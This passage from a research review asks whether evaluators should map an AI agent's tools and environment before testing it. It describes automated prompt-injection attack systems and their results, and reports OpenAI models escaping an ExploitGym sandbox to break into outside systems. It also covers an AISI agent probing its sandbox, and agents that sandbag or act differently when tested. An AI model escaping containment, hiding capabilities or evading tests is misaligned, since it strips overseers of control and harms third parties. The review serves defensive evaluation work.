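In both experiments, though, students reported fewer threats of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of the other four kinds, partly because elevation of privilege applies to fewer elements of a diagram. The gap still matters to an evaluator, because elevation of privilege includes an agent getting access that nobody meant to give it. Tuma also found that the students' insider threats were very often unrealistic. An agent that misuses its own account is a kind of insider, so people may be worst at thinking of the threats that matter most for dangerous capabilities.

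### Deciding what matters before looking for threats

*Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a version that aims to help teams find the most important threats even if they overlook half of them. Fifteen people at two automotive companies took part, with one team per method at each company. At the first company, both teams analysed an app for updating the software in a truck's control units. At the second, they analysed a rig for testing self-driving components.

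Ordinary STRIDE is "risk-last", because the team ranks the threats only after going through the whole diagram. By then it may have spent hours on threats it will discard.

eSTRIDE is "risk-first". Before looking for threats, the team lists the assets, meaning the things worth protecting, and decides how much the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each one matter. It also adds its security assumptions to the diagram, such as which channels are encrypted. It then follows each high-priority asset from its source to its destination, and considers only threats to the properties that matter. In the truck example, the integrity of the new software is a high priority but its confidentiality is not. The team therefore follows the software from the company's storage to the control unit, looking for ways to alter it and ignoring ways to read it. There is no ranking at the end.

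| | Company 1, risk-last | Company 1, risk-first | Company 2, risk-last | Company 2, risk-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority threats | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Medium-priority threats | 2 | 1 | 22 | 10 |
| Low-priority threats | 6 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| Valid threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Total time | 3h50 | 5h10 | 7h00 | 5h45 |

The teams were similarly productive overall, but the risk-first teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats, while the risk-last teams found more of the other threats. At the first company, the risk-last team finished early, according to an earlier version of *Finding Security Threats That Matter* that covered only that company (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019). At the second company, the risk-first team finished early.

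The risk-first teams did not find the serious threats sooner. In the first company, the risk-last team had found three of its four high-priority threats by the end of the first working day. The risk-first team had found only one, because it had spent the day on assets. An evaluator who has access to an agent for only a day or two may therefore gain less from a careful ranking of assets.

The 2019 version also shows that the reports differed in quality. Of the risk-last team's 27 threats, 15 had too little detail for the researchers to judge. One entry, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked," is too vague to write a test from. The risk-first team described the same threat by stating what data an attacker would collect and what that data would give access to.

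The comparison is suggestive at best. Each company had only one team per method, so it is hard to tell whether a better result came from the method or the team. The researchers had also invented eSTRIDE, and one of them graded the threats and their priorities, consulting the companies on unclear cases.

Dangerous-capability evaluations usually start from a severe harm, so the risk-first procedure should suit them. Evaluators would name the harm, map what an agent would need to cause it, and leave the rest of the map for later. However, the study did not test the procedure's assumption that the serious threats lie along the paths of the important assets. With the office agent, an analyst who followed the customer records from their store would miss the spreadsheet of customers that an employee had saved among the company files. The study also offers no evidence on whether mapping should come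 before testing, because both teams in each company drew a diagram first.

### Do professionals do better than students?

The two companies had no reference list, so Tuma and colleagues could not calculate recall. However, they counted the valid threats that the two teams in each company had in common. If one team's list is a fair sample of the threats that exist, the share of it that the other team also found is a rough estimate of the other team's recall.

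In the first company, the risk-last team found 12 valid threats and the risk-first team found 13, with six in common. The estimates are therefore 6/13 = 46% for the risk-last team and 6/12 = 50% for the risk-first team. In the second company, the teams found 40 and 32 threats, with 14 in common, which gives 14/32 = 44% and 14/40 = 35%. These figures fall within the students' range. They may be too low, because the methods led the teams towards different threats, or too high, because some threats are easy for everyone to find. Either way, two competent teams analysing the same system produced lists that mostly did not overlap, so an evaluator who relied on one team's list would miss many threats.

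Security expertise seems to affect the kind of threats people find more than the number. Most participants in the first company had security training or were experts, while those in the second were novices at best. The novices found valid threats about twice as fast. But only 21 of their 72 threats were high-priority, compared with 12 of 25 in the first company, and they reported no elevation-of-privilege threats. Since the companies analysed different systems, expertise may not explain all of these differences.

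The more experienced teams were slower partly because they argued about whether each attack was feasible, and they rejected many that they thought were not. This is a sensible way to save time when analysing a truck, but it is riskier for an AI agent because the analysts are judging what an attacker could do, which is what the evaluation is supposed to measure. A feasibility filter that improves precision for conventional software could therefore reduce recall for agents. Evaluators could keep a list of the rejected attacks and try the ones that take little effort anyway.

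### Threats that analysts assume away

In *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) collected 640 assumptions from 96 STRIDE models of the same system, which produces and delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Ninety-one of the models came from students and five from experts. The analysts worked from a ready-made diagram and had two and a half hours.

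The students used 58% of their assumptions to rule threats out and the experts used 74% of theirs, although five experts are too few for a firm comparison. One assumption was that encryption keys "are stored safely", which removes every threat that starts with a stolen key. About 70% of the students' assumptions and 58% of the experts' stated a condition without explaining how it affected the list of threats. If the condition later proved false, somebody would have to work out which threats to put back.

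Only about 9% of the assumptions referred to the attacker, even implicitly. This omission may do little harm when security analysts all have roughly the same hacker in mind, but it is serious when the attacker might be the agent, because an attack that one model cannot carry out may be easy for the next. If an assumption such as "the agent cannot guess this password" is written down, the evaluator at least knows what to check when the model changes.

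Other assumptions stated facts that a data flow diagram cannot show, such as the existence of copies of two data stores on several machines. Van Landuyt and Joosen argue against using these diagrams as the only basis for threat analysis. They want analysts to add models of attackers and of trust, and to keep them up to date as the system changes.

Evaluators could usefully test the assumptions that analysts make to rule out threats. The office agent's analyst assumed that the web reader only reads, and this hid six routes. Testing each such assumption would have exposed the problem, provided the tester tried submitting a form. This need not take long, since the average student wrote between six and seven assumptions, of which about four excluded threats.

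### Threat models at work, and the comparison nobody made

The trials supplied their analysts with documents, which real organisations may not have. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 practitioners at seven large organisations. The practitioners had trouble obtaining documentation of their systems' architecture, deciding how much to include, and following up on the results, which they mostly did ad hoc. Tuma reviewed 26 threat analysis techniques and found that they lacked a clear definition of when the analysis is done.

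The practitioners valued threat modelling for finding threats and for teaching developers to think about security. But most wanted the initiative to come from the developers, and warned that people who are forced to do it lose interest and treat it as a formality. This is a reason to be cautious about requiring a map before any test can start, because such a rule could produce many maps that nobody has thought about.

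Some practitioners also said that a threat model makes penetration testing simpler. In their organisations, the penetration test often checked whether developers had put the planned defences in place, and found problems that the team had left unresolved. Mapping an agent before testing it follows the same order, which people with experience of it seem to like. However, all of them worked in security and were directly involved in threat modelling, and Verreydt and colleagues did not measure whether threat modelling helped the tests find more problems.

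None of these studies compares testing with a map of the system to testing without one. Every team in the trials drew a diagram or was given one, and no team went on to attack the system it had analysed.

The closest thing to a comparison comes from the third year at KU Leuven, when the four teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, all four neglected authentication, meaning how the system checks who a user is, and assumed that some check existed, even though their instructions had asked them to cover it. Afterwards, they required passwords that were hard to guess, sessions that expired and encrypted channels for login details, and they often considered how the system should prove its identity to customers. They also began to plan for failed controls.

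Scandariato and colleagues treat this as a preliminary observation that calls for a full experiment. It suggests that working through a diagram systematically makes people notice things they had taken for granted. But the outcome was a better list of requirements, which doesn't show that testing would improve. Without a control group, the study also can't rule out that a fifth team would have thought of expiring sessions after spending another 74 hours rereading its requirements.

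## Trials with automated testers that map before they attack

The students and engineers in those trials stopped once they had a list of threats. Some automated testers map an AI agent, then attack it and count the attacks that succeed, so researchers can judge the map by its effect on that count instead of by the quality of a list. These experiments are the closest anyone has come to testing whether mapping first helps, but they measure prompt injection, in which the agent is the victim.

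### How ASPIRE works

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system for developers who want to find weaknesses in their own agents. Most of the team works at Google.

ASPIRE starts from a description of the agent's role, tools and data sources, without running the agent. It identifies the places where an outsider could plant text (such as a mailbox or calendar), the tools that retrieve that text, and the tools that could do harm with it. It then derives a list of possible harmful consequences from the tools that can change something or reveal private data. It also lists ways to manipulate the agent. So far this is much like the source-to-action tracing that produced the office agent's routes.

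ASPIRE then joins these parts into a graph and records the evidence for each link. One path might run from a calendar entry, through the tool that reads the calendar and the agent's planning, to the tool that sends email. In an illustration by He and colleagues, the agent retrieved the planted calendar text in all four tests and went on to send an email in two. A confirmation step blocked another path. A third path, into the agent's memory, was still untested, which made it the obvious target for the next tests.

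In each of eight rounds, two components driven by language models propose up to eight tests each, for a maximum of 128 per run. The "Explore expert" looks for consequences that no test has yet achieved, while the "Exploit expert" repeats and extends attacks that worked or nearly worked. A proposal specifies only a consequence, a method and a place to plant text. Another component writes that text and an innocent user request that should lead the agent to read it.

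A test succeeds only if fixed rules confirm that the harmful action happened and the record links it to the planted text. If the test fails, a model identifies where the attack stalled. The agent may never have opened the calendar, or may have read the text and ignored it. ASPIRE updates the graph with this information before the next round. It also carries general lessons from one run to the next, such as when to give up on an entry point.

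### ASPIRE's results

He and colleagues ran ASPIRE mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a workplace, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace. Gemini-3.7-Flash powered both the attacker and the target, a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. On AgentDojo, 52.4% of ASPIRE's tests succeeded, compared with 0.7% for the best of three rival methods. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and more complicated tasks, the figures were 37.8% and zero.

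They then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The success rates below are for AgentDojo. Each combination of consequence, method and entry point that worked at least once counts as one distinct weakness.

| Version of ASPIRE | Tests that succeeded | Distinct weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 52.4% | 96 |
| Explore expert only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Exploit expert only, confined to candidates from the first mapping | 45.5% | 24 |
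| One general-purpose model instead of the two experts | 34.7% | – |
| No graph | 0.0% | 0 |

The count of weaknesses is generous, since it includes the same harmful action through the same entry point again if a different method works. Still, a tester working from habit could easily miss some of them. In the Slack simulation, ASPIRE planted text in the title of a channel that contained no messages, and the agent took email addresses from the title and invited outsiders to the workspace. A tester who thinks of Slack as a place for sending messages might never try channel titles, but an inventory of everything the agent's tools return would include them.

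A success rate alone can mislead. The confined version was good at repeating known attacks, and *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that it succeeded more often than the Explore-only version but found fewer than a third as many weaknesses.

Cost is less of an obstacle for automated testers than it was for the human teams. ASPIRE cost between $0.23 and $2.00 per weakness found, depending on the model and the benchmark.

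### A fixed map and a revised one

The confined version could only use candidates from the mapping that ASPIRE made before running any tests. Those candidates led to 24 working attacks, so a map based only on descriptions of the agent was useful. But the full loop found 96, which suggests that the first mapping missed most of what there was to find.

The confined version may have run fewer tests, but that can't account for most of the gap. With one expert instead of two, and the same limit of eight proposals per expert, it would have had at most 64 tests in a run instead of 128. The Explore-only version would have had the same limit, and it found 81.

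The experts' instructions better explain part of it. The Exploit expert's job is to confirm and extend known weaknesses, so it would probably have found fewer new ones even if it could have tested any candidate. The restriction also limited which candidates could be tested, which is not quite the same as freezing the graph. A cleaner experiment would keep both experts and all eight rounds but stop updating the graph after the first mapping.

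Even so, the comparison favours a revised map. The confined version found a quarter as many weaknesses as the full loop. In the simple model, a team that never looks beyond its map breaks even by mapping first only if the map contains at least 63% of the dangerous routes. A first map that contained only a quarter of them would fall far short. A quarter is probably too low an estimate in one respect, given the Exploit expert's instructions, and too high in another, because the full loop may have missed weaknesses beyond the 96 it found.

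### Does the collapse without a graph show that mapping first works?

The drop from 52.4% to zero doesn't isolate the effect of the first map, though it looks like the strongest evidence for mapping first. ASPIRE uses its graph in every round, so removing the graph takes away both the initial map and the running record of which paths have worked, which were blocked and which remain untested. Either loss might account for the drop.

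He and colleagues did not report a comparison with a version that starts with an empty graph and fills it in as the tests run. If that version also found about 96 weaknesses by the eighth round, the first mapping would be only a convenience. The case for mapping first would be much stronger if that version spent most of its rounds discovering what it could have read in the tool descriptions.

A score of zero in all seven simulated environments is also surprisingly low, because other attackers succeed without a mapping stage. AutoPI, built by Damianakis and Psounis, works through a catalogue of 132 ways to construct a prompt injection and revises the injections that fail. It solved more than 70% of AgentDojo's scenarios against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B.

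That figure is not comparable with ASPIRE's 52.4%. AutoPI's figure counts a scenario as solved if any of its many attempts works, while ASPIRE's rate counts every test separately. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt would solve a scenario 73% of the time if it made 132 independent attempts. The two also targeted different models.

AutoPI also starts with information that ASPIRE has to work out. For each scenario, the benchmark supplies the user's task, the attacker's goal and the place to plant the text. AutoPI's success shows that an attacker can do without a mapping stage when it is given the attack route, which an evaluator testing an unfamiliar agent doesn't have.

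The comparison with rival methods has a similar problem. *VeriGrey* (2026), which scored 0.7%, keeps the user's request fixed during a test campaign and searches for planted text that achieves preset goals. ASPIRE chooses its own goals and writes the user's request, so it can drop a goal that the agent resists and try an easier one. This raises its success rate whether or not its map is any good.

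The rivals can work in other settings. When He and colleagues ran VeriGrey against the older Gemini-2.5-Flash, it averaged 67.8% on AgentDojo by its own measure of success. Newer models seem to resist familiar attacks. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tried AgentDojo's stock attack four times on each of ten tasks, and it had no effect on any of the models. Other instructions planted in the same record had more effect. The near-zero scores may therefore be due as much to fixed tasks and ageing attacks as to the lack of a map.

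Some of ASPIRE's advantage came from lessons carried over from earlier runs. Without them, its success rate fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. The rate also depended on the attacker's model, and with three other models in that role it was between 23.9% and 26.5% on AgentDojo. All of these rates were well above the rivals', but He and colleagues designed ASPIRE and also chose and ran the comparisons, so an independent replication would be valuable.

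### Choosing the entry point in advance

A smaller experiment, in *MUZZLE* (2026), comes closer to isolating the effect of the initial map. *MUZZLE* tests agents that browse the web. It first records what the agent reads and clicks during an ordinary task. A component called the Grafter then ranks the parts of the pages where an attacker could plant text, and the attack starts with the highest-ranked one.

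To see whether the ranking helped, the researchers switched off all later feedback and tried three ways of choosing the entry point. The attacker tried to make the agent add an unauthorised person to a software project. With the Grafter's choice and specially prepared text, the attack succeeded fully in two of five runs. With a random or fixed choice, it never succeeded.

The attacking program usually couldn't edit the randomly chosen element. The fixed choice was the title of an issue, and the planted text was too long for it. The observed run led the Grafter to larger text fields that the agent read. A map can usefully provide this information, though a tester could also have learned about the title's length limit from one failed attempt.

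Five runs are very few. In the main experiment, the same attack on the same model had no full successes in five runs before feedback, but it had two in the comparison of entry points. The difference between the Grafter and the other choices is therefore no larger than the difference between two batches of runs with the Grafter.

Feedback mattered more. In five runs on each of 11 harmful goals, MUZZLE had nine full successes on its first attempts and 18 after it had used its failures to rewrite the text or change the entry point. Some of the improvement came from better wording, so it doesn't measure the effect of map revision alone, but it is consistent with ASPIRE's results. MUZZLE also draws its first map by running the agent, which fits the revisable version of the proposal better than the strict one.

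### Mapping an agent from outside

ASPIRE starts with the developer's descriptions, but an outsider has to get the same information from the agent. In *Know Your Agent* (July 2026), Eliav, Lenga and colleagues argue that agents should be tested the way penetration testers work, with reconnaissance at every step of an attack. They set out what an attacker would want to know about an agent, how the attacker would use each piece of knowledge, and which weaknesses in agents make that knowledge useful.

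Their system, also called Know Your Agent, puts this into practice without access to the agent's code. It probes the agent, builds a profile of it and uses the profile to write more effective prompt injections. Eliav and colleagues evaluated the system on security benchmarks and on a real coding agent, and released it with its benchmarks and baselines. Evaluators can likewise ask what each fact about the agent is for, and their profiles should leave out facts that wouldn't change any test.

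To show that a profile helps, testers have to run the same attack on the same deployments with and without the recovered information, as *PolicySniff* (2026) points out. That paper infers an agent's rules from its activity on a shared graphics processor. AgentDojo includes a small comparison of this kind, using the names of the user and the model. Correct names helped the attack modestly, while wrong names weakened it substantially. Names are a tiny part of what a map contains, but the result suggests that a wrong map can be worse than none.

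*Interrogators* (Samson, 2025), a study for the security training organisation SANS Institute, tested how accurately a program called Agent Interrogator can map an agent from outside by questioning it in ordinary language. The program finds out what the agent can do in general terms, then asks about the specific tools behind each ability. The sample output on the *agent interrogator* software page lists each tool's name, inputs and type of result.

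Samson used three versions of a deliberately weak banking agent and questioned each one 20 times. The basic version had two tools. The program found both in 19 runs and missed both in the other, apparently because of a temporary error. The next version also had Gmail tools, connected through Model Context Protocol, which the agent's built-in instructions did not describe. In its best runs, the program found every tool on both versions.

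The last version had no tools, so it tested whether the program would report tools that didn't exist. It reported none in 20 runs, which is reassuring, but the true rate of false reports could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

Typical runs were less complete than the best ones. On the version with Gmail, the program found the first nine tools every time, but it found some later ones much less often:

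- removing a label from an email: 75% of runs
- removing a label from a conversation: 55%
- replying to an email: 45%

Samson attributes the decline to a limit of five rounds of questions, which kept costs down. If the runs are independent, repeating the process five times would find the reply tool at least once with probability 1 − 0.55^5, or 95%.

Overlooking some tools matters more than overlooking others. Removing a label is harmless, but replying to an email can send data out. An evaluator who overlooked the office agent's ability to send email would miss six of its 21 routes.

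Agent Interrogator produces only part of a map, a list of tools. It does not establish whether software enforces a permission, and if one of the tools is itself an agent, the program doesn't question that agent about its own tools. Samson also did not test whether the list would improve a later evaluation. An evaluator with the developer's configuration files would get most of this information faster by reading them. Interrogation is more useful as a cross-check, because it can reveal tools that the files omit. The check would work poorly on a model that had some reason to hide a tool, a problem that did not arise with Samson's weak banking agent.

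### From prompt injection to dangerous capabilities

These trials can inform a dangerous-capability test only if the hard part of that test is finding the route. This was largely true for ASPIRE. An agent with email and banking tools already knows how to send a message or make a payment, so the tester only has to find the right place and pretext. Testing whether an agent can reach a private store or get around a permission is a similar problem, so the results plausibly carry over. They carry over much less to testing whether an agent can break into a hardened network, because the agent may know the route but lack the skill.

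Even in prompt injection, the result sometimes depends on the agent's skill. In MUZZLE's 55 runs, the target agent, built on the older model GPT-4o, took up the attacker's goal 43 times but completed it only 18 times. A security tester would count the other 25 attempts as partial successes, but an evaluator of dangerous capabilities would want to know why the agent failed, since a stronger model might succeed.

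Long tasks weaken the case for applying these results to tests for dangerous capabilities. ASPIRE attacked successfully through all 27 entry points in the two benchmarks. It also triggered 25 of the 27 tools that can change something on AgentDojo, but only 27 of 63 on AgentDyn. He et al. attribute the lower rate to actions that require several earlier steps. Dangerous capabilities usually involve such long chains, and marking the last step on a map doesn't make the earlier ones easier to complete.

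The feedback would also have to reflect what the agent can actually do. ASPIRE revises its graph based on where each attempt stalled, which works when the agent is trying to do its task. A model that was deliberately underperforming could make an open path look blocked, and each revision would then steer the tests further from that path. ASPIRE sensibly does not count a failed attempt as proof of security. Evaluators should be at least as cautious and retest paths that seem blocked, using a different task or a script that makes the same tool calls.

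*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct link, because the agent in its experiments is the attacker. The researchers gave five hacking agents, all running on Gemini 3 Pro, the same 50 vulnerable web systems. Each agent first had to identify the flaw in a system. If it failed, the researchers told it what the flaw was and let it go on to the attack.

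Working from the model's own knowledge, the agents identified 48% to 58% of the flaws. Once they had the right identification, they exploited 48% to 66%, or 62% to 90% when they also had a library of verified attack templates.

An ordinary end-to-end test would have missed much of this ability. The best attacker without the library identified 54% of the flaws and exploited 66% when it knew what they were. If the two skills are unrelated, it would exploit about 36% if it had to identify them first. An evaluator might report that figure as the agent's hacking ability, although a criminal who identified the flaws personally could use the agent to exploit nearly twice as many.

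The map that helps here is of the target, not the agent. An evaluator could run the same task with and without the map to distinguish an agent that cannot find a way in from an agent that cannot exploit one. Weak reconnaissance may no longer limit the strongest attackers, since Gemini 3 Pro is well behind today's best models and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy without anyone identifying the flaws for it. But when a model fails the end-to-end test, running it again with the map is an easy way to find out how close it came.

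## Experiments that change what the agent can reach

The argument for mapping first relies on the assumption that an agent's results depend on its affordances. Researchers can check this by keeping the model the same and changing its tools, harness or network access. If the results hardly change, a map of those things would do little to help evaluators choose or interpret tests.

### Taking away a tool

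The experiment closest to dangerous capabilities comes from the joint exercise that also tested agents in eight languages. In the cybersecurity part of *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two unnamed models hacking puzzles from the Cybench and Intercode benchmarks. The models normally had tools for typing commands into a terminal and running Python programs. The researchers removed one kind of tool at a time and ran the puzzles again without changing the prompt, which still mentioned the missing tool.

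Success rates fell only slightly. Python and the terminal's command language were both still installed on the machine, so the agents could, for example, run terminal commands from inside a Python program. But without the Python tool, token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other.

These agents could do almost the same things in both set-ups, because they could still run code on that machine after a tool was removed. Yet an evaluator who only listed their tools would have recorded an important difference. The map therefore needs to cover the software on the machine as well as the tools that the harness offers. Under a tight token limit, an evaluator might also have concluded that the agents couldn't do tasks that only took more effort. Seah and colleagues suggest more disruptive changes for future tests, such as uninstalling Python.

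Network access may have mattered more. An automated scan of the Intercode transcripts found failed internet connections on almost all of the roughly 40 puzzles that the agents usually failed, and on very few of the easier ones. Missing software usually turned up in the same runs. The lack of a connection may have made those puzzles hard, or the agents may have tried the internet only once they were stuck. Rerunning the puzzles with a connection would help show which explanation is right. An evaluator who had compared what each puzzle needed with what the sandbox contained would have known in advance which ones to rerun.

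### Swapping the harness

More studies change the whole harness, which makes it harder to tell what caused a difference, because each harness has its own tools, prompts, time limits and ways of handling errors. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on three sets of tasks. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 and GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in a harness called OpenHands. In a harness called PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Each score comes from one run per task, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the change between harnesses, where Claude went from five tasks ahead to 19 behind, a swing of 38 percentage points.

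Some of the causes would not appear in a list of tools and permissions, so the map should also include time limits and stopping rules. PI sets no default time limit on terminal commands, and 34 runs got stuck on a command that never finished. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action. This ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them the model Kimi K3 was repeating an incomplete request to edit a file. An evaluator who saw only the scores might have concluded that Kimi lacked the skill, but it succeeded on one of those tasks with the same design in two other harnesses.

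The software connecting a harness to a benchmark can also affect the score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which one harness's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when researchers replaced a basic version of this software with a complete one.

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects in *ShellBench*, which tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as finding a restaurant that suits everyone at a dinner party. The models' average success rates ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%, while the harnesses' averages ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%. Koc and colleagues conclude that the harness had little effect on performance or safety. However, if a harness helps some models and hurts others, the changes can cancel out in its average. Muse Wonder Full succeeded 56.0% of the time in one harness and 38.1% in another, and three different models each ranked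 first in at least one harness.

Some of these differences don't reflect ability. On the restaurant task, GPT-6.1 Sol failed eight of nine attempts in one harness only because it did not name the required source files. In another harness, it failed for that reason once in nine attempts.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) is more relevant to dangerous capabilities because it tests long AI research and development tasks. Three models ranked in the same order in all three harness settings, and the harness mainly affected how much their results varied between runs.

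The evidence is also divided on how much the harness affects an agent's behaviour under attack. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) planted hostile instructions in 128 workflows and ran four models in each of three harnesses. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded 54.7% of the time in one harness and 12.6% in another. MiniMax M3 was the safest of the four models in two harnesses, and GLM-5.2 was the safest in the third. But in *ActBench* (2026), changing the model moved the attack success rate by 84.3 percentage points, while attacks on one fixed model succeeded at least 73.7% of the time in every harness.

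| Study | Tasks | Effect of changing the harness | Did the order of the models change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Hard command-line work | Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in one harness and 30% in another | Yes |
| Koc and colleagues | Everyday tasks | Up to 18 points for one model, but about 2 points on average | Yes, mostly among models with similar averages |
| *Beyond Final Scores* | AI research and development | At most 0.035 on a model's best-of-three score | No |
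| Bai and colleagues | Ordinary work with planted instructions | Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded 13% to 55% of the time | Yes, including which was safest |

The model usually matters more than the harness, but particular pairings can do much better or worse than the model's or the harness's average suggests. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a result from one harness holds in another. These studies are weaker evidence about affordances, because the harnesses they compared mostly let the agent do the same kinds of things, and none compares an agent that can send email with one that can't.

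### OpenAI's test with a production harness

Changing the agent's instructions as well as its harness had a much larger effect in experiments by OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside the scope of its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, replacing the lightweight, generic instructions that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models with the harness and instructions of a released product could reduce the model's propensity to compromise such infrastructure to less than 1% of its original level.

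This result is striking but rough. OpenAI's technical report attributes the drop to the ChatGPT harness in one place and to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another. The harness and the instructions changed together, so either could have caused it. Codex's instructions are a plausible cause because they encourage the model to stay within bounds. The original rate also can't be inferred from the size of the drop, since falls from 50% to 0.5% and from 1% to 0.01% are both hundredfold.

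Tests without the production set-up can therefore greatly overstate how often a product would misbehave, but they are still useful. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without its production classifiers to find out the most its models could do. According to OpenAI, those classifiers would have flagged the models' work as unsafe, so testing with them on would have measured the classifiers more than the models' hacking skill. The production instructions presumably don't reduce that skill, and someone who stole the model could leave them out.

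OpenAI also used the bare set-up in practice. The models broke out of a research environment that lacked the product's instructions, so a low rate in the product would have given false reassurance about the research agents. A hundredfold reduction may not be enough when there are many runs. If an agent compromised outside systems in 5% of runs, the reduction would lower this to 0.05%, which is still 50 compromises in 100,000 runs.

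A map lists the agent's standing instructions, which no software enforces, so an evaluator can run the test with and without them. The run without them gives a better idea of what the agent could do, and the difference between the two results shows how much the company relies on the model to follow them.

### Asking a model what it would do

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask what the model would do, often with a choice of answers, but never let it act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such tests examine a different system from the agent built on the same model.

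One example is a model that works inside an AI company and is about to be replaced. In a questionnaire, the model reads that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then has to say whether it will. An agent in that position would see people arranging lunch, a cheerful email about an upgrade, the fire safety policy and a folder of deployment files. Nobody would tell it that it had a choice to make. The agent could also take many more actions than the questionnaire's two options, and it could adjust its plan after seeing each result. Its harness might also give it a memory and prompt it to plan.

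*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models on their own with the same models in harnesses designed for scientific work. An automated attack that adapts its prompts got GPT-5.5 to comply with 2% of harmful requests when the model was on its own, and with 38% to 60% when it was in a harness. However, some combinations of model, harness and prompt left compliance unchanged or reduced it.

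The best evidence on the other side is from Gringras (2026). *Safety Under Scaffolding* tested six models on four sets of safety questions, both directly and through three harnesses. Across 60,112 scored answers, two of the harnesses lowered the share of safe answers by less than one percentage point. The third lowered it by 7.3 points, but it split each question into parts and usually dropped the multiple-choice options, which may have changed the measurement more than the model's safety. In a separate comparison, switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks.

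This is good evidence that a harness need not change a model's answers much on average, but weaker evidence that the answers predict actions, because the models were still answering questions. One harness offered a calculator, a way to search the prompt and a scratchpad, but the models used these tools in only about a quarter of the records. No model had access to an email account, so the tests could not show whether it would misuse one. The averages also hid large differences. With the harness that split up the questions, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 16.8 points fewer safe answers on a test of whether models flatter the user's opinions, while Llama 4 gave 18.8 points more. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

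Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that questionnaires may be valid for systems that only chat. They suggest checking a questionnaire on models that researchers have trained to misbehave. If it identifies those models across a range of harnesses and situations, it measures at least something relevant. Until then, worrying answers are a good reason to build a realistic test, but skipping one because the answers are reassuring would be unwise. Their argument concerns propensities and excludes capability tests, but a similar gap exists for capabilities because tools often let an agent do things that its model can't do alone.

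### An agent that mapped its own sandbox

The AI Security Institute (AISI) put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in one of its sandboxes and told it to find out as much as possible about how and why it was there. At first the agent had no outside network access beyond the internal connections to its language models. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that it worked out:

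- the name of the organisation
- the full name of the employee who was running it
- the cloud provider and the hardware
- how the institute routes its requests to language models and authenticates them
- an accurate timeline of some of the institute's research

AISI tried to harden the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

An evaluator could use an agent like this to help draw the map. Agent Interrogator, a program that questions an agent about its tools, relies on the agent's own reports. An agent exploring its surroundings can find things that nobody wrote down, and the evaluator could compare its findings with the written map to find errors. But a failure to find something proves little, because a stronger model might find it. The exploring agent should therefore be at least as capable as the one the evaluator plans to test.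 The exploration also needs its own containment, because the agent's instructions are to probe for whatever it can find.

The experiment also shows how easily evaluators leave things off their own maps. AISI had built the sandbox, knew what it wanted to hide and had several chances to fix the leaks. An organisation new to this would probably overlook more. People drawing a map tend to focus on what an agent can do, such as open a file or contact a server, and may forget to list what it can learn from its surroundings.

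The agent's discoveries fall short of a dangerous capability. It learned an employee's name, for example, but did not use it to deceive anyone. AISI had told the agent to investigate, so the experiment shows what it could find out, not how often it would look unprompted. But the information could help an agent find a weak point to attack, and it could leak if the agent included it in a request to an outside service.

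### When the agent recognises the test

OpenClaw also inferred that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. An agent that knows this may behave better than it would in deployment, so a propensity test would understate the risk. It may also deliberately do badly, which would hide a capability. Removing every revealing detail may not help, since an empty environment can also be a sign of a test, as AISI points out.

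For decades, malware analysts have dealt with malicious programs that check whether they are running in a sandbox and behave harmlessly if they are. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could do something similar if they work over many steps, can inspect their surroundings and have some incentive to appear safe. The paper relies on analogy and earlier studies, and does not measure how much an agent's behaviour changes.

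They recommend that evaluators list everything an agent can observe and consider how it might use those clues, which would add a column to the map. They also suggest letting the agent use realistic versions of production services while blocking any action that can't be undone. This avoids an empty environment, which could reveal the test, but the evaluator then has to keep each realistic detail from leaking. Invented employees and projects would be safer than real ones, if they are convincing.

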